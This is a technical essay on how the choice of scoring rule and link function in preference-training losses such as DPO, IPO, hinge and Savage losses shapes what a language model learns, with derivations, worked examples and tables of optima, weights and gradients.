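# Does the choice of scoring rule change what a preference-trained model learns?

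## Scoring rules and preference training: the background

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers show annotators a prompt with two responses, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind of response the annotators favour. They do this by minimising a loss, a number computed from the model's output and the annotators' choices. Many of these losses were used earlier in weather forecasting and statistics as scoring rules, which are functions that assign a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known.

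Suppose two teams train the same starting model on the same comparisons, one minimising a logarithmic loss and the other a squared error. On any pair of responses, both losses are lowest when the model's probability that an annotator will prefer the first response equals the true probability. The two teams therefore have the same target, but their models can still differ because sharing a target does not determine how a model behaves when it misses.

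### From comparisons to a margin

The data consist of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the response that an annotator preferred. Because annotators disagree, each pair has a true preference probability, η, which is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first response. If 70 of every 100 annotators would choose the first response, η is 0.7. Training data seldom include η and usually record only individual choices, often just one per pair.

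To learn from such choices, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each response a single hidden score, its reward r. The chance that annotators prefer response A to response B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference of rewards matters: rewards of 5 and 4 give the same probability, 0.73, as rewards of 1 and 0. The assumption has some bite. If annotators favour A over B by two to one, and B over C by three to one, Bradley-Terry implies that they favour A over C by six to one, and it has no room for a population that favours C. It is also one choice among many. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the quality of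 each response as a random draw and the preference probability as the chance that one draw exceeds the other. Bradley-Terry follows if the draws come from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) of fixed shape.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard way of using this model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a language model on good examples, then train a reward model, often a copy of the same network with one extra layer that outputs a single number per response. The reward model's loss, averaged over the preference pairs, is

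−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses with high reward. It also applies a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, does away with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It exploits the fact that the last stage of RLHF has an exact solution. Write π(A) for the probability that the trained model gives to response A, and π₀(A) for the reference model's probability. The best possible π is

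π(A) = π₀(A) · exp(r(A)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerator over every possible response to the prompt. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, derives this by rewriting the whole objective as a KL divergence between π and the reweighted reference model on the right-hand side, plus a term that does not involve π. A KL divergence reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the right-hand side must be the optimum.

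Z is far too expensive to compute for a language model, but DPO never needs it. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(A) = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) + β log Z. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt and drops out of their difference:

z = r(A) − r(B) = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)).

The margin z is the number a model gives a pair. For a reward model it is the difference of rewards, and for DPO it is β times the difference of log-probability ratios. DPO minimises −log σ(z) on pairs where the annotator chose A, and −log σ(−z) where they chose B. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function there is a language model whose log-ratios, multiplied by β, reproduce it up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and so never affects a comparison.

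A small β lets the model move far from its reference model to express a fairly mild preference. For example, a preference probability of 0.7 corresponds to a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. To reach that margin, the model has to raise the odds of A against B about fivefold from their level in the reference model when β = 0.5, and about 4,800-fold when β = 0.1. The 0.7 describes annotators' preferences, so a model that has learned η = 0.7 perfectly need not produce A seven times for every three times it produces B.

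### Fitting preferences is forecasting

Both procedures produce a margin z for each pair of responses, and σ(z) converts it into the probability that the next annotator prefers the first response. This probability is a forecast of a yes-or-no event, like a 70 per cent chance of rain, and the label records whether the event happened. A reward model and a DPO-trained language model compute z differently, but in both cases the forecast is scored with a logarithmic loss.

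Rafailov and colleagues call this binary classification, which is accurate but incomplete. A classifier only needs a predicted probability on the correct side of one half. The logarithmic loss also distinguishes between 0.6 and 0.9, and in DPO that difference determines how much the language model changes.

In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate two theories. Bradley-Terry is a theory of human choice. The logarithmic loss comes from the theory of proper losses, which they credit to the statistician Leonard Savage and which is much more general than Bradley-Terry. Their main theorem is that any admissible pair of reward and loss functions is compatible with any choice model in their framework. A developer can therefore change the scoring rule while keeping the logistic curve, or change the curve (statisticians call the map from probability to margin the link) while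 keeping the rule.

The forecast determines only the margin, so a model can improve its forecast by making the rejected response much less likely, even if the preferred response also becomes somewhat less likely. Lambert shows a training run of Olmo 1B, a small open model, in which the gap between preferred and rejected responses widens, although the probability of the preferred ones can fall.

### Scoring rules and propriety

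The theory began with a complaint about weather forecasters. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that a forecaster who knows the grading formula may find it easier to study the formula than the weather, and may then issue something other than an honest opinion. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, called this "hedging" or "playing the system" and proposed a squared-error score that leaves nothing to gain from it. One example in the paper has ten occasions, with rain on three of them. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another, and so must give the same number every time, does best by saying 0.3, the actual frequency. That earns a score of 0.42, against 0.44 for saying 0.2 each time. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so these figures are twice what the modern formula gives.)

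In general terms, let p be the stated probability that the first response wins, and let the outcome y be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule S(p, y) assigns a loss to each combination, lower being better. If the true probability is η, the expected loss of stating p is

L(p; η) = η · S(p, 1) + (1 − η) · S(p, 0).

The rule is proper if stating η is at least as good as stating anything else, that is, if L(η; η) ≤ L(p; η) for every p and η. It is strictly proper if equality holds only at p = η, which makes η the unique best answer. For example, a rule that assigns a loss of 1 when the outcome with the lower stated probability happens, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. When η = 0.7, it gives 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 the same expected loss, while a strictly proper rule gives 0.7 a lower expected loss than the other two.

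Three strictly proper scoring rules are common in the literature. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) state them as rewards in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Below, they are written as losses for a yes-or-no event, with the linear score added for contrast.

| Rule | Loss if y = 1 | Loss if y = 0 | Strictly proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −log p | −log(1 − p) | yes |
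| Brier | (1 − p)² | p² | yes |
| Spherical | 1 − p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) | 1 − (1 − p)/√(p² + (1 − p)²) | yes |
| Linear | 1 − p | p | no |

For the Brier rule the proof takes two lines. Multiplying out the expected loss gives

L(p; η) = η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η).

The last term does not depend on p, and the square is zero only at p = η.

The proofs for the logarithmic and spherical rules are nearly as short. Under the logarithmic rule, L(p; η) exceeds L(η; η) by the KL divergence between the true and stated distributions, which is zero only when they are equal. Under the spherical rule, the expected loss is 1 minus the dot product of (η, 1 − η) with the unit vector in the direction of (p, 1 − p). The dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, which means p = η.

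The linear score is 1 minus the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 0.8 incurs a loss of 0.2 if the event occurs. The expected loss, η + (1 − 2η)p, is linear in p, so the best report is 1 when η is above one half and 0 when it is below. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, likewise conclude that the best strategy for weather forecasters under this score is always to hedge to 0 or 1. In preference training, a linear loss on the stated probability would push the model towards certainty even on a pair that divides annotators 51 to 49.

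The theory developed over the two decades after Brier. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952, John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956, and Winkler and Murphy apparently coined the word "proper" in 1968. Savage's 1971 paper used such rules as a foundation for subjective probability and characterised all of them. In loss form, the construction starts with any strictly concave curve over the interval from 0 to 1. The two losses for a report p are the heights of the tangent at p at the two ends of the interval, and the tangent's height at η is the expected loss of reporting p. A strictly concave curve lies below each of its tangents except where they touch, so the expected loss is lowest when p = η. Every such curve therefore yields a strictly proper rule, and there are infinitely many curves. Gneiting and Raftery made the characterisation rigorous in 2007 and extended it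 from finite lists of outcomes to general ones.

### One pair, graded four ways

Suppose an annotator prefers the first response in a pair with probability η = 0.7, and there are three possible reports of that probability. Under the logarithmic rule, a report of 0.9 gives a loss of −log 0.9 = 0.105 when the annotator prefers the first response and −log 0.1 = 2.303 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.765. The remaining values are calculated the same way.

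| Stated probability | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.293 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.238 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.340 |

The logarithmic, Brier and spherical losses are all lowest at a report of 0.7 because they are proper scoring rules. The linear loss keeps falling, reaching 0.300 at a report of 1. None of these losses reaches zero, even for a perfect forecast, because annotators disagree about this pair.

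The rows for 0.5 and 0.9 show two reports that miss the true probability by the same distance. The Brier rule scores them equally. The logarithmic rule penalises the overconfident report, 0.9, much more heavily. Its penalty is 0.154 more than that of the truthful report, compared with 0.082 more for the underconfident report, 0.5. The spherical rule reverses that order and gives 0.9 the better score. All three rules are strictly proper, so they give the truthful report the best score, but they rank the wrong reports differently. Statisticians summarise this difference in a weight function.

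### What propriety leaves open

Strict propriety concerns only the minimum of the expected loss. A trained model reaches that minimum only if it has unlimited data, enough flexibility to match η on every pair, and an optimiser that runs to convergence.

A model's flexibility matters even when data are unlimited. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper rules will rank imperfect forecasts differently however many outcomes one collects, and that no choice of rule avoids this. For the pair above, a model that could state only 0.5 or 0.9 would settle on 0.5 if trained with the logarithmic rule and on 0.9 if trained with the spherical rule, while the Brier rule would not favor either. Real networks are less restricted, but they use the same parameters for every pair, so improving the forecast on one pair can worsen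 it on another.

Gneiting and Raftery state that, as the sample grows, the parameters with the best average score approach the true ones under any strictly proper rule, provided that the model contains the true parameters. This agreement does not hold for small samples, where Waghmare and Ziegel write that the rules have different "inductive biases or regularization effects". But a small sample alone does not make the rules disagree. If ten annotators label one pair, seven of them choose the first response, and the model can set the probability for that pair freely, the best-scoring probability is exactly 0.7 under every strictly proper rule. The rules give different results when the model has to apply what it learns from some pairs to others, which is the purpose of training a reward model or a language model.

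Training usually stops before it converges. DPO usually starts with the trained model equal to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every forecast is 0.5. Each scoring rule has its own slope between 0.5 and η, so two runs that use different rules and stop after the same number of steps will generally have moved their forecasts by different amounts.

Scale causes a related difficulty. Multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant does not affect propriety, so theorists treat the two versions as equivalent, but they can have different effects in training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows this for a learner that must give something up to acquire information. Rescaling the loss leaves the honest report optimal but changes how much information is worth acquiring. Similarly, doubling a loss doubles every step of plain gradient descent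 and halves the relative weight of any separate penalty in the objective. An experimenter who swaps one rule for another without matching their scales therefore changes the scale as well as the rule. This problem arises in the experiments in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which train a language model to forecast events using several rules as rewards. An unreadable answer receives −8 under the logarithmic reward, −1 under the Brier reward and 0 under the spherical reward, and this falls further below the average answer's reward under some rules than under others.

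## Which preference losses share an optimum

A scoring rule takes a probability p, but a preference-trained model produces a margin z, so a link ψ relates them by z = ψ(p). In *Composite Binary Losses*, Reid and Williamson (2009) call a scoring rule combined with a link a "composite loss", or a "proper composite loss" if the scoring rule is proper. Most preference-training losses have this structure, although papers usually write them as a single formula in z.

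DPO combines the logarithmic rule, −log p, with the logistic link, ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), whose inverse is σ. Substituting p = σ(z) into −log p gives the DPO loss, log(1 + e^(−z)). *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the squared loss (1 − z)². Its link is linear, ψ(p) = 2p − 1, and maps [0, 1] onto [−1, 1]. Substituting z = 2p − 1 into the squared loss gives 4(1 − p)², four times the Brier loss.

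Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, turned this into a general method that applies a binary classification loss f to the margin. Three of the six losses they tabulate already had a preference method (DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses the hinge loss of support vector machines). They also prove that training a language model directly on f has the same optimum as fitting a reward model with f and then running the last stage of RLHF. Results about optima therefore apply to both reward models and direct methods.

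### Deriving the optimum

Let f(z) be the loss when the annotator prefers the first response. If the annotator prefers the second, the same margin counts the other way and the loss is f(−z). On a pair with true preference probability η, the expected loss is

η f(z) + (1 − η) f(−z).

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so η f′(z) = (1 − η) f′(−z). Solving for η gives

η = f′(−z) / [f′(−z) + f′(z)].

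For the squared loss, the two slopes are f′(z) = −2(1 − z) and f′(−z) = −2(1 + z), so η = (1 + z)/2 and z = 2η − 1. For the exponential loss e^(−z), from the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, the slopes are −e^(−z) and −e^z, so η = σ(2z) and the best margin is half the log-odds of η.

The right-hand side of the formula depends only on the loss. Reid and Williamson prove that it is the loss's inverse link, and that a differentiable margin loss is a proper composite loss with only this link, except where the loss has flat stretches. Using a different link to convert margins to probabilities gives results that are inconsistent with the training. A developer who chooses f therefore chooses both a link and a scoring rule.

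The table applies the same calculation to eight losses, for η strictly between 0 and 1 and not equal to one half.

| Loss | f(z) | Scoring rule | Link | Infinite-data optimum | At η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | logarithmic | logistic | log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.85 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | Brier | logistic | log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.85 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | boosting, √((1 − p)/p) | half the logistic | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.42 |
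| Squared (IPO) | (1 − z)² | Brier | linear | 2η − 1 | 0.40 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | Brier | linear | 2η − 1 | 0.40 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | linear | none recovers η | 1 or −1 | 1 |
| Ramp | (1 − z)/2, kept between 0 and 1 | linear | none recovers η | any z ≥ 1, or any z ≤ −1 | any z ≥ 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | linear | none recovers η | +∞ or −∞ | +∞ |

Two losses are matched if they have the same infinite-data optimum on every pair, after rescaling β if necessary. The logistic and Savage losses are matched without rescaling. The exponential loss matches them when its β is half of DPO's, because the language model must then move equally far from its reference model. The squared and truncated quadratic losses match each other but not the other three.

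### Why DPO and IPO have different targets

DPO and IPO both use strictly proper rules, and each recovers η exactly if one converts its margins to probabilities using its own link. But the two links assign different margins to the same η, and the margin determines how far the language model moves.

No choice of β removes the difference between DPO's and IPO's targets. Let ρ be the difference of log-probability ratios, so that z = βρ. If IPO's β is half of DPO's, the two targets are close for pairs that nearly split the annotators, but the gap widens as the annotators agree more. In units of 1/β, where β is DPO's, DPO's target for ρ is 0.85 at η = 0.7, 2.20 at η = 0.9 and 4.60 at η = 0.99, while IPO's is 0.80, 1.60 and 1.96. As η approaches 1, DPO's target grows without limit, while IPO's never exceeds 2.

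Azar and colleagues set out to change the link. They start from an objective that rewards a language model for the average of Ψ(η), where Ψ is an increasing function of the preference probability η, and subtracts a KL penalty. Under Bradley-Terry, setting Ψ to the log-odds gives DPO. Setting it to the identity gives IPO, hence the name. The squared loss is only a practical way to fit the result. They object to the log-odds because a small rise in a probability already near 1 counts as much as a large rise near one half. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4 to the log-odds, about as much as going from 0.5 to 0.92. The concern is most serious when each pair has a single label.

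An experiment that compares DPO with IPO therefore changes the rule and the link together, and a difference in results could come from either. The Savage loss separates them, since it has DPO's link and IPO's rule:

- Logistic against Savage changes the rule and keeps the link.
- Savage against squared keeps the Brier rule and changes the link.
- Squared against truncated quadratic keeps the optimum and changes only the loss on margins beyond 1 or −1.

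The last comparison, between the squared and truncated losses, is clean in a narrower sense. The two losses use the same rule and the same link for margins between −1 and 1, but margins outside that range don't correspond to any probability. If the annotator chose the first response and the margin is 3, the squared loss pulls the margin back towards 1, while the truncated loss doesn't change it. The comparison therefore tests the right tail of the loss. The optima also differ at η = 1, where any margin of 1 or more minimises the truncated loss but only a margin of exactly 1 minimises the squared loss.

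The remaining combination, a logarithmic rule with a linear link, gives the loss −log((1 + z)/2). This loss is infinite at a margin of z = −1 and undefined below that, and a language model's margins can fall to −1 or lower.

### IPO's τ and DPO's β

Differences in notation can also cause confusion. Azar and colleagues write the regularisation strength as τ, and their loss pulls ρ towards 1/(2τ) on every labelled pair. Tang and colleagues write the loss for the same method as (βρ − 1)², which pulls ρ towards 1/β. The two targets are equal when β = 2τ.

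For DPO, however, the τ in the paper by Azar and colleagues is β, so the same τ allows very different amounts of movement under DPO and IPO. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.7, DPO's target for ρ is 8.5, the 4,800-fold rise in odds from the earlier example. IPO's target is 0.4/0.2 = 2, or about a sevenfold rise. A study that gives both methods the same τ changes the scoring rule, the link and the effective regularisation at once.

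The two ways of writing IPO also differ in scale, because (βρ − 1)² = β²(ρ − 1/β)². At β = 0.1, (βρ − 1)² is one hundredth of the squared distance between ρ and its target, 1/β, so a learning rate that suits one version may not suit the other.

### The link as a theory of choice

The optima in the table treat each pair separately. A reward model, however, gives every response one number, so the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Whether real preferences can satisfy this depends on the link. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer A to B and 70 per cent prefer B to C. Under the logistic link (the Bradley-Terry model), about 84 per cent must then prefer A to C. Under the linear link, 90 per cent must. If the first two figures are 80 per cent, the linear link requires 110 per cent, which is impossible.

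The squared loss still has a well-defined optimum in such cases. Azar and colleagues show that if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from one distribution, the optimal ρ for A against B is the difference between their average win rates against that distribution, divided by τ. With only two, equally likely responses, this reduces to the table's formula. For example, if annotators always prefer the first response, its average win rate is ¾, counting a comparison with itself as an even split, and the other's is ¼. The optimal ρ is therefore 0.5/τ, which equals (2η − 1)/β when β = 2τ. With more responses, the optimum is generally a compromise between pairs.

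### The Savage loss is not convex

With p = σ(z), the Savage loss is (1 − p)², which is the Brier loss. It is not convex in z, although Tang and colleagues list it in a table of convex losses. Its slope with respect to z, −2p(1 − p)², is steepest at p = 1/3 and approaches zero as the model becomes more confidently wrong.

Reid and Williamson give a general test for whether a loss is convex, using only its scoring rule and link. The logarithmic rule with the logistic link passes at every probability, and so does the Brier rule with the linear link. The Brier rule with the logistic link passes only at probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3. Convexity therefore depends on the combination of rule and link.

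How much a non-convex loss matters depends on whether the pairs share parameters. For any proper composite loss with an invertible link, the slope of the expected loss on one pair is (p − η) times a factor that is never negative, where p is the model's predicted preference probability and η is the true one. The slope can change sign only where p = η, so the curve has a single valley even if the loss is not convex. If each pair had its own adjustable margin, gradient descent on the Savage loss would move toward the optimum from any starting point, though slowly from some. But pairs in a neural network share parameters, and a sum of single-valleyed curves can have several valleys. The logistic loss avoids this problem in models that are linear in their parameters. Deep networks are not, so neither loss is guaranteed to have a single valley when training them.

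### A family of losses with DPO's optimum

In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) construct a family of losses matched to DPO, which they call Bregman preference optimisation. They describe a pair of responses by a ratio instead of a probability. In the data, the ratio is (1 − η)/η, the odds against the first response being preferred. In the model, it is R = e^(−z). Training should make the two ratios equal.

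To measure the mismatch they take a strictly convex function h, draw its tangent at R, and compute the gap between h and the tangent at the data ratio. This gap is called a Bregman divergence. It is zero only when the ratios agree, whatever h is. Nobody can compute it directly, because η is unknown, but Kim and colleagues prove that it equals the average over labelled pairs of

f(z) = R h′(R) − h(R) − h′(1/R), with R = e^(−z),

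up to a constant that does not depend on the model.

One choice of h gives log(1 + R), the DPO loss. Others come from statistical methods for estimating the ratio of two distributions. One of these, KLIEP, gives R + log R, or e^(−z) − z in terms of the margin. Its slopes at z and −z are −(1 + e^(−z)) and −(1 + e^z). Putting them into the formula for the optimum gives η = σ(z), as for DPO. The family also includes the Savage loss and any other smooth loss that has the logistic link and a negative slope everywhere, so its members use different scoring rules with the same link.

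Kim and colleagues also show that h affects the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction. They propose one version with a scaling constant of 4, which makes its gradient equal to DPO's at the start of training, when every R is 1. This removes the initial difference in scale that usually complicates replacing one rule with another. Their family differs from f-DPO, an earlier method that keeps the logarithmic loss but replaces the KL penalty with another divergence, which changes the optimal policy.

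### Losses that learn only the sign

The last three losses in the table are versions of the linear score, the improper rule whose best report is always 0 or 1. The sigmoid loss is 1 − p with the logistic link, so its optimal margin is infinite. The ramp loss is 1 − p with a linear link cut off at 0 and 1. The hinge loss is twice the ramp loss for margins between −1 and 1, but it keeps rising as the margin falls below −1, where the ramp loss is constant.

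Reid and Williamson explain the hinge loss by smoothing its corner and computing the link of the smoothed version. As the smoothed loss approaches the hinge, the probabilities for margins between −1 and 1 all approach one half, from above for positive margins and from below for negative ones, so only the sign of the margin remains informative.

A loss is ranking-consistent, or "classification-calibrated" in the literature, if its optimum has the right sign on every pair. For a convex loss f, this requires only that f′(0) < 0, a condition Tang and colleagues impose on every loss in their family. Reid and Williamson prove that a loss is strictly proper exactly when its optimal predicted probability falls on the correct side of every threshold between 0 and 1, whereas ranking consistency requires this only at one half.

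In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that a loss with the weaker property, ranking consistency, still leads to a reward that orders responses as the true reward does. They also prove that RLHF with any such reward produces a language model with a higher average true reward than the reference model. They assume that majorities prefer the response with the higher true reward, that the data cover every pair, and that the reference model has room to improve. They are interested in the sigmoid and ramp losses because these are robust to wrong labels.

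The guarantee is modest, because "better than the reference model" does not specify how much better. It also requires a single reward function that is optimal on every pair, and with the hinge loss there may not be one. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, 55 per cent prefer B to C and 65 per cent prefer A to C, with all three pairs equally common. The hinge loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 1 on each pair, but if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2. The average loss is lowest when A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B and C have the same reward, so the reward function does not reflect the preference for B over C.

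### Why the scoring rule must be symmetric

In weather forecasting the two outcomes are different things. A flood agency may care more about the gap between 1 and 5 per cent than about the gap between 95 and 99, and it can choose a proper rule that penalises errors accordingly. Preference data give no such opening. Which response comes first in a pair is arbitrary, and swapping them reverses the label, flips the sign of the margin and turns p into 1 − p. The loss has to stay the same, so

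S(p, 1) = S(1 − p, 0).

This constrains the weight function. For a differentiable proper rule, Reid and Williamson state the weight as

w(p) = −S′(p, 1)/(1 − p) = S′(p, 0)/p,

where the prime means the slope with respect to the stated probability. Differentiating the swap condition gives S′(p, 1) = −S′(1 − p, 0). Substituting this into the first expression for the weight gives S′(1 − p, 0)/(1 − p), which is w(1 − p). The weight function is therefore its own mirror image around one half: a preference loss cares about errors near 0.9 exactly as much as about errors near 0.1.

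A developer could still apply an asymmetric rule to pairs in random order. Each comparison would then appear in each order half the time, so the rule would average out to a symmetric one with weight [w(p) + w(1 − p)]/2. The asymmetry remains only if the order depends on some property of the responses, for example if the longer response always comes first. Otherwise, the many asymmetric rules in the forecasting literature have no direct counterpart in preference training.

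### What the theorem of Zhou and colleagues permits

Symmetry also clears up an apparent contradiction between the main theorem of Zhou and colleagues and the result that each loss has only one link. They prove that for any loss that strictly increases as the margin gets worse, and any strictly increasing function from margins to probabilities, some strictly proper scoring rule fits both.

The proof constructs the scoring rule from the chosen loss. Rewriting the loss in terms of p gives one half of the rule, S(p, 1). The two expressions for the weight must agree, so the other half has slope S′(p, 0) = −S′(p, 1) · p/(1 − p). Integrating this slope gives S(p, 0).

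The theorem allows any admissible loss to be combined with any choice model, including models in which annotators may decline to choose, and the loss need not be convex. The framework also covers two popular modifications of DPO, one that adds a fixed offset to the margin and one that corrects for response length. It excludes losses that fall and then rise as the margin grows, such as IPO's squared loss, which rises once the margin passes 1.

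But the theorem does not require the two halves of the rule to be mirror images. With the logistic link, the sigmoid loss is S(p, 1) = 1 − p. The construction supplies S(p, 0) = −p − log(1 − p), and the pair is strictly proper, so the expected loss is lowest at p = η. Preference training never uses that second half. When the annotator prefers the second response, the loss is instead p, the mirror image of the first half. The result is the linear score, whose optimum is an infinite margin. A model trained with a loss that satisfies the theorem may therefore learn only which side of one half η lies on. Recovering η requires a symmetric rule, and Reid and Williamson found that the loss then determines its link.

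The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one admissible loss to another. Zhou and colleagues call most of their map "still blank". They run a toy experiment with one non-convex loss and leave the rest for others to explore.

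## How each loss weights its errors

Matched losses agree on the best margin for every pair, so they can differ only in how they penalise other margins. The weight function w(p) describes the scoring rule's contribution to that penalty. Its formula in terms of slopes is easy to compute but hard to interpret, and describing it in terms of decisions makes its meaning clearer.

### A scoring rule as a sum of decisions

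Suppose a developer will replace response B with response A only if more than 80 per cent of annotators prefer A. This policy makes sense if a wrong replacement has a loss of 0.8 and a missed one has a loss of 0.2, because replacing B then has the lower expected loss exactly when η is above 0.8. For a general threshold c, the two losses are c and 1 − c. A developer who relies on a forecast p replaces B when p is above c, so the forecast affects the loss only through which side of c it falls on. This loss is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one.

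Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, explain that every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of such threshold losses. They credit the most general form of the result to a 1989 paper by Mark Schervish. The weight on threshold c is w(c), and for the common rules the two halves of the loss are

S(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc and S(p, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc.

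The first integral is (1 − p)², the Brier loss, when w(c) = 2, and −log p, the log loss, when w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). A scoring rule is strictly proper if its weight w(c) is positive almost everywhere.

A wrong forecast does harm only at thresholds between the forecast and the truth. If η is 0.7 and the model's forecast p is 0.9, a developer with a threshold of 0.6 replaces B either way, but one with a threshold of 0.8 replaces B only because the forecast is wrong. Adding up the harm over all thresholds gives the excess loss, ∫ (c − η) w(c) dc from η to p.

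These weights explain why the rules ranked reports of 0.5 and 0.9 differently in the earlier example, where the true probability was 0.7. The logarithmic weight rises from 4.0 at 0.5 to 4.8 at 0.7 and 11.1 at 0.9, so the logarithmic rule penalizes overshooting more than undershooting. The Brier weight is constant, so the Brier rule penalizes both errors equally. The spherical weight falls from 2.8 to 2.3 and then 1.3, so the spherical rule penalizes overshooting less.

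The next table gives the weight functions. The scale of a scoring rule is arbitrary, so the last three columns show each weight as a multiple of its value at 0.5. The weights are symmetric around 0.5, so the same figures hold at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01.

| Rule | w(p) | At 0.7 | At 0.9 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (boosting) | ½ (p(1 − p))^(−3/2) | 1.30 | 4.63 | 127 |
| Logarithmic | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 1.19 | 2.78 | 25.3 |
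| Brier | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | (p² + (1 − p)²)^(−3/2) | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Beta, a = b = 2 | p(1 − p) | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

For small errors, the excess loss is roughly ½ w(η)(p − η)², where p is the predicted probability, η is the true probability, and w(η) is the weight the loss gives to errors at η. Under the Brier rule, predicting 0.98 when the true probability is 0.99 produces the same excess loss as predicting 0.49 when it is 0.5. Under the logarithmic rule, the first error produces about 16 times as much excess loss as the second.

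The last row of the table belongs to the beta family, which Buja and colleagues introduced. Its weight is

w(p) = p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1),

where a and b are constants that the developer chooses. (The original names are α and β, but β already has a meaning here.) Setting both to −½ gives the exponential loss's rule, 0 gives the logarithmic rule and 1 gives the Brier rule, apart from constant factors. As both grow, the weight gathers around one half, and in the limit only the majority preference counts. The spherical rule lies outside the family.

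When a and b differ, the rule emphasises either high or low probabilities. Preference losses must be symmetric, so they can only use rules with a = b. A developer can therefore emphasise pairs that divide annotators or pairs on which they nearly agree, but cannot favour one end of the probability scale. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* includes among its training rewards a rule with a = b = 8, which puts most of its weight on probabilities near one half.

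### From weights to gradients

Training adjusts the margin z, so the effect of a weight also depends on the link. Suppose the annotator preferred the first response. The loss changes with p at the rate −(1 − p) w(p), and under the logistic link p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives the strength with which gradient descent raises the margin:

pull = (1 − p) · w(p) · p(1 − p).

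In the table, p is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice. The pull simplifies to 1 − p for the logarithmic rule and is 2p(1 − p)² for the Brier rule. The exponential loss has the same optimum as DPO when its β is half as large, and its pull is then ½√((1 − p)/p).

| p | Margin | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical | Exponential, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 4.97 |
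| 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.162 | 0.109 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.354 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

Part of the difference between the logarithmic and Brier columns is due to scale. Doubling the Brier loss would make the two pulls equal at p = 0.5, where DPO starts. At p = 0.01, the logarithmic pull would still be 25 times as strong as the doubled Brier pull.

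*An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression (2023)* generalizes this comparison to every consistent margin loss. The gradient of such a loss equals the gradient of the log-likelihood multiplied by an even function, one that takes the same value at z and −z. Under the logistic link, this function is w(p) · p(1 − p), which is 1 for the logarithmic rule and 2p(1 − p) for the Brier rule. Training with the Savage loss is therefore the same as running DPO with each pair's gradient multiplied by 2p(1 − p). This multiplier is equally small at p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, so the Brier rule gives confident forecasts little weight whether they are right or wrong.

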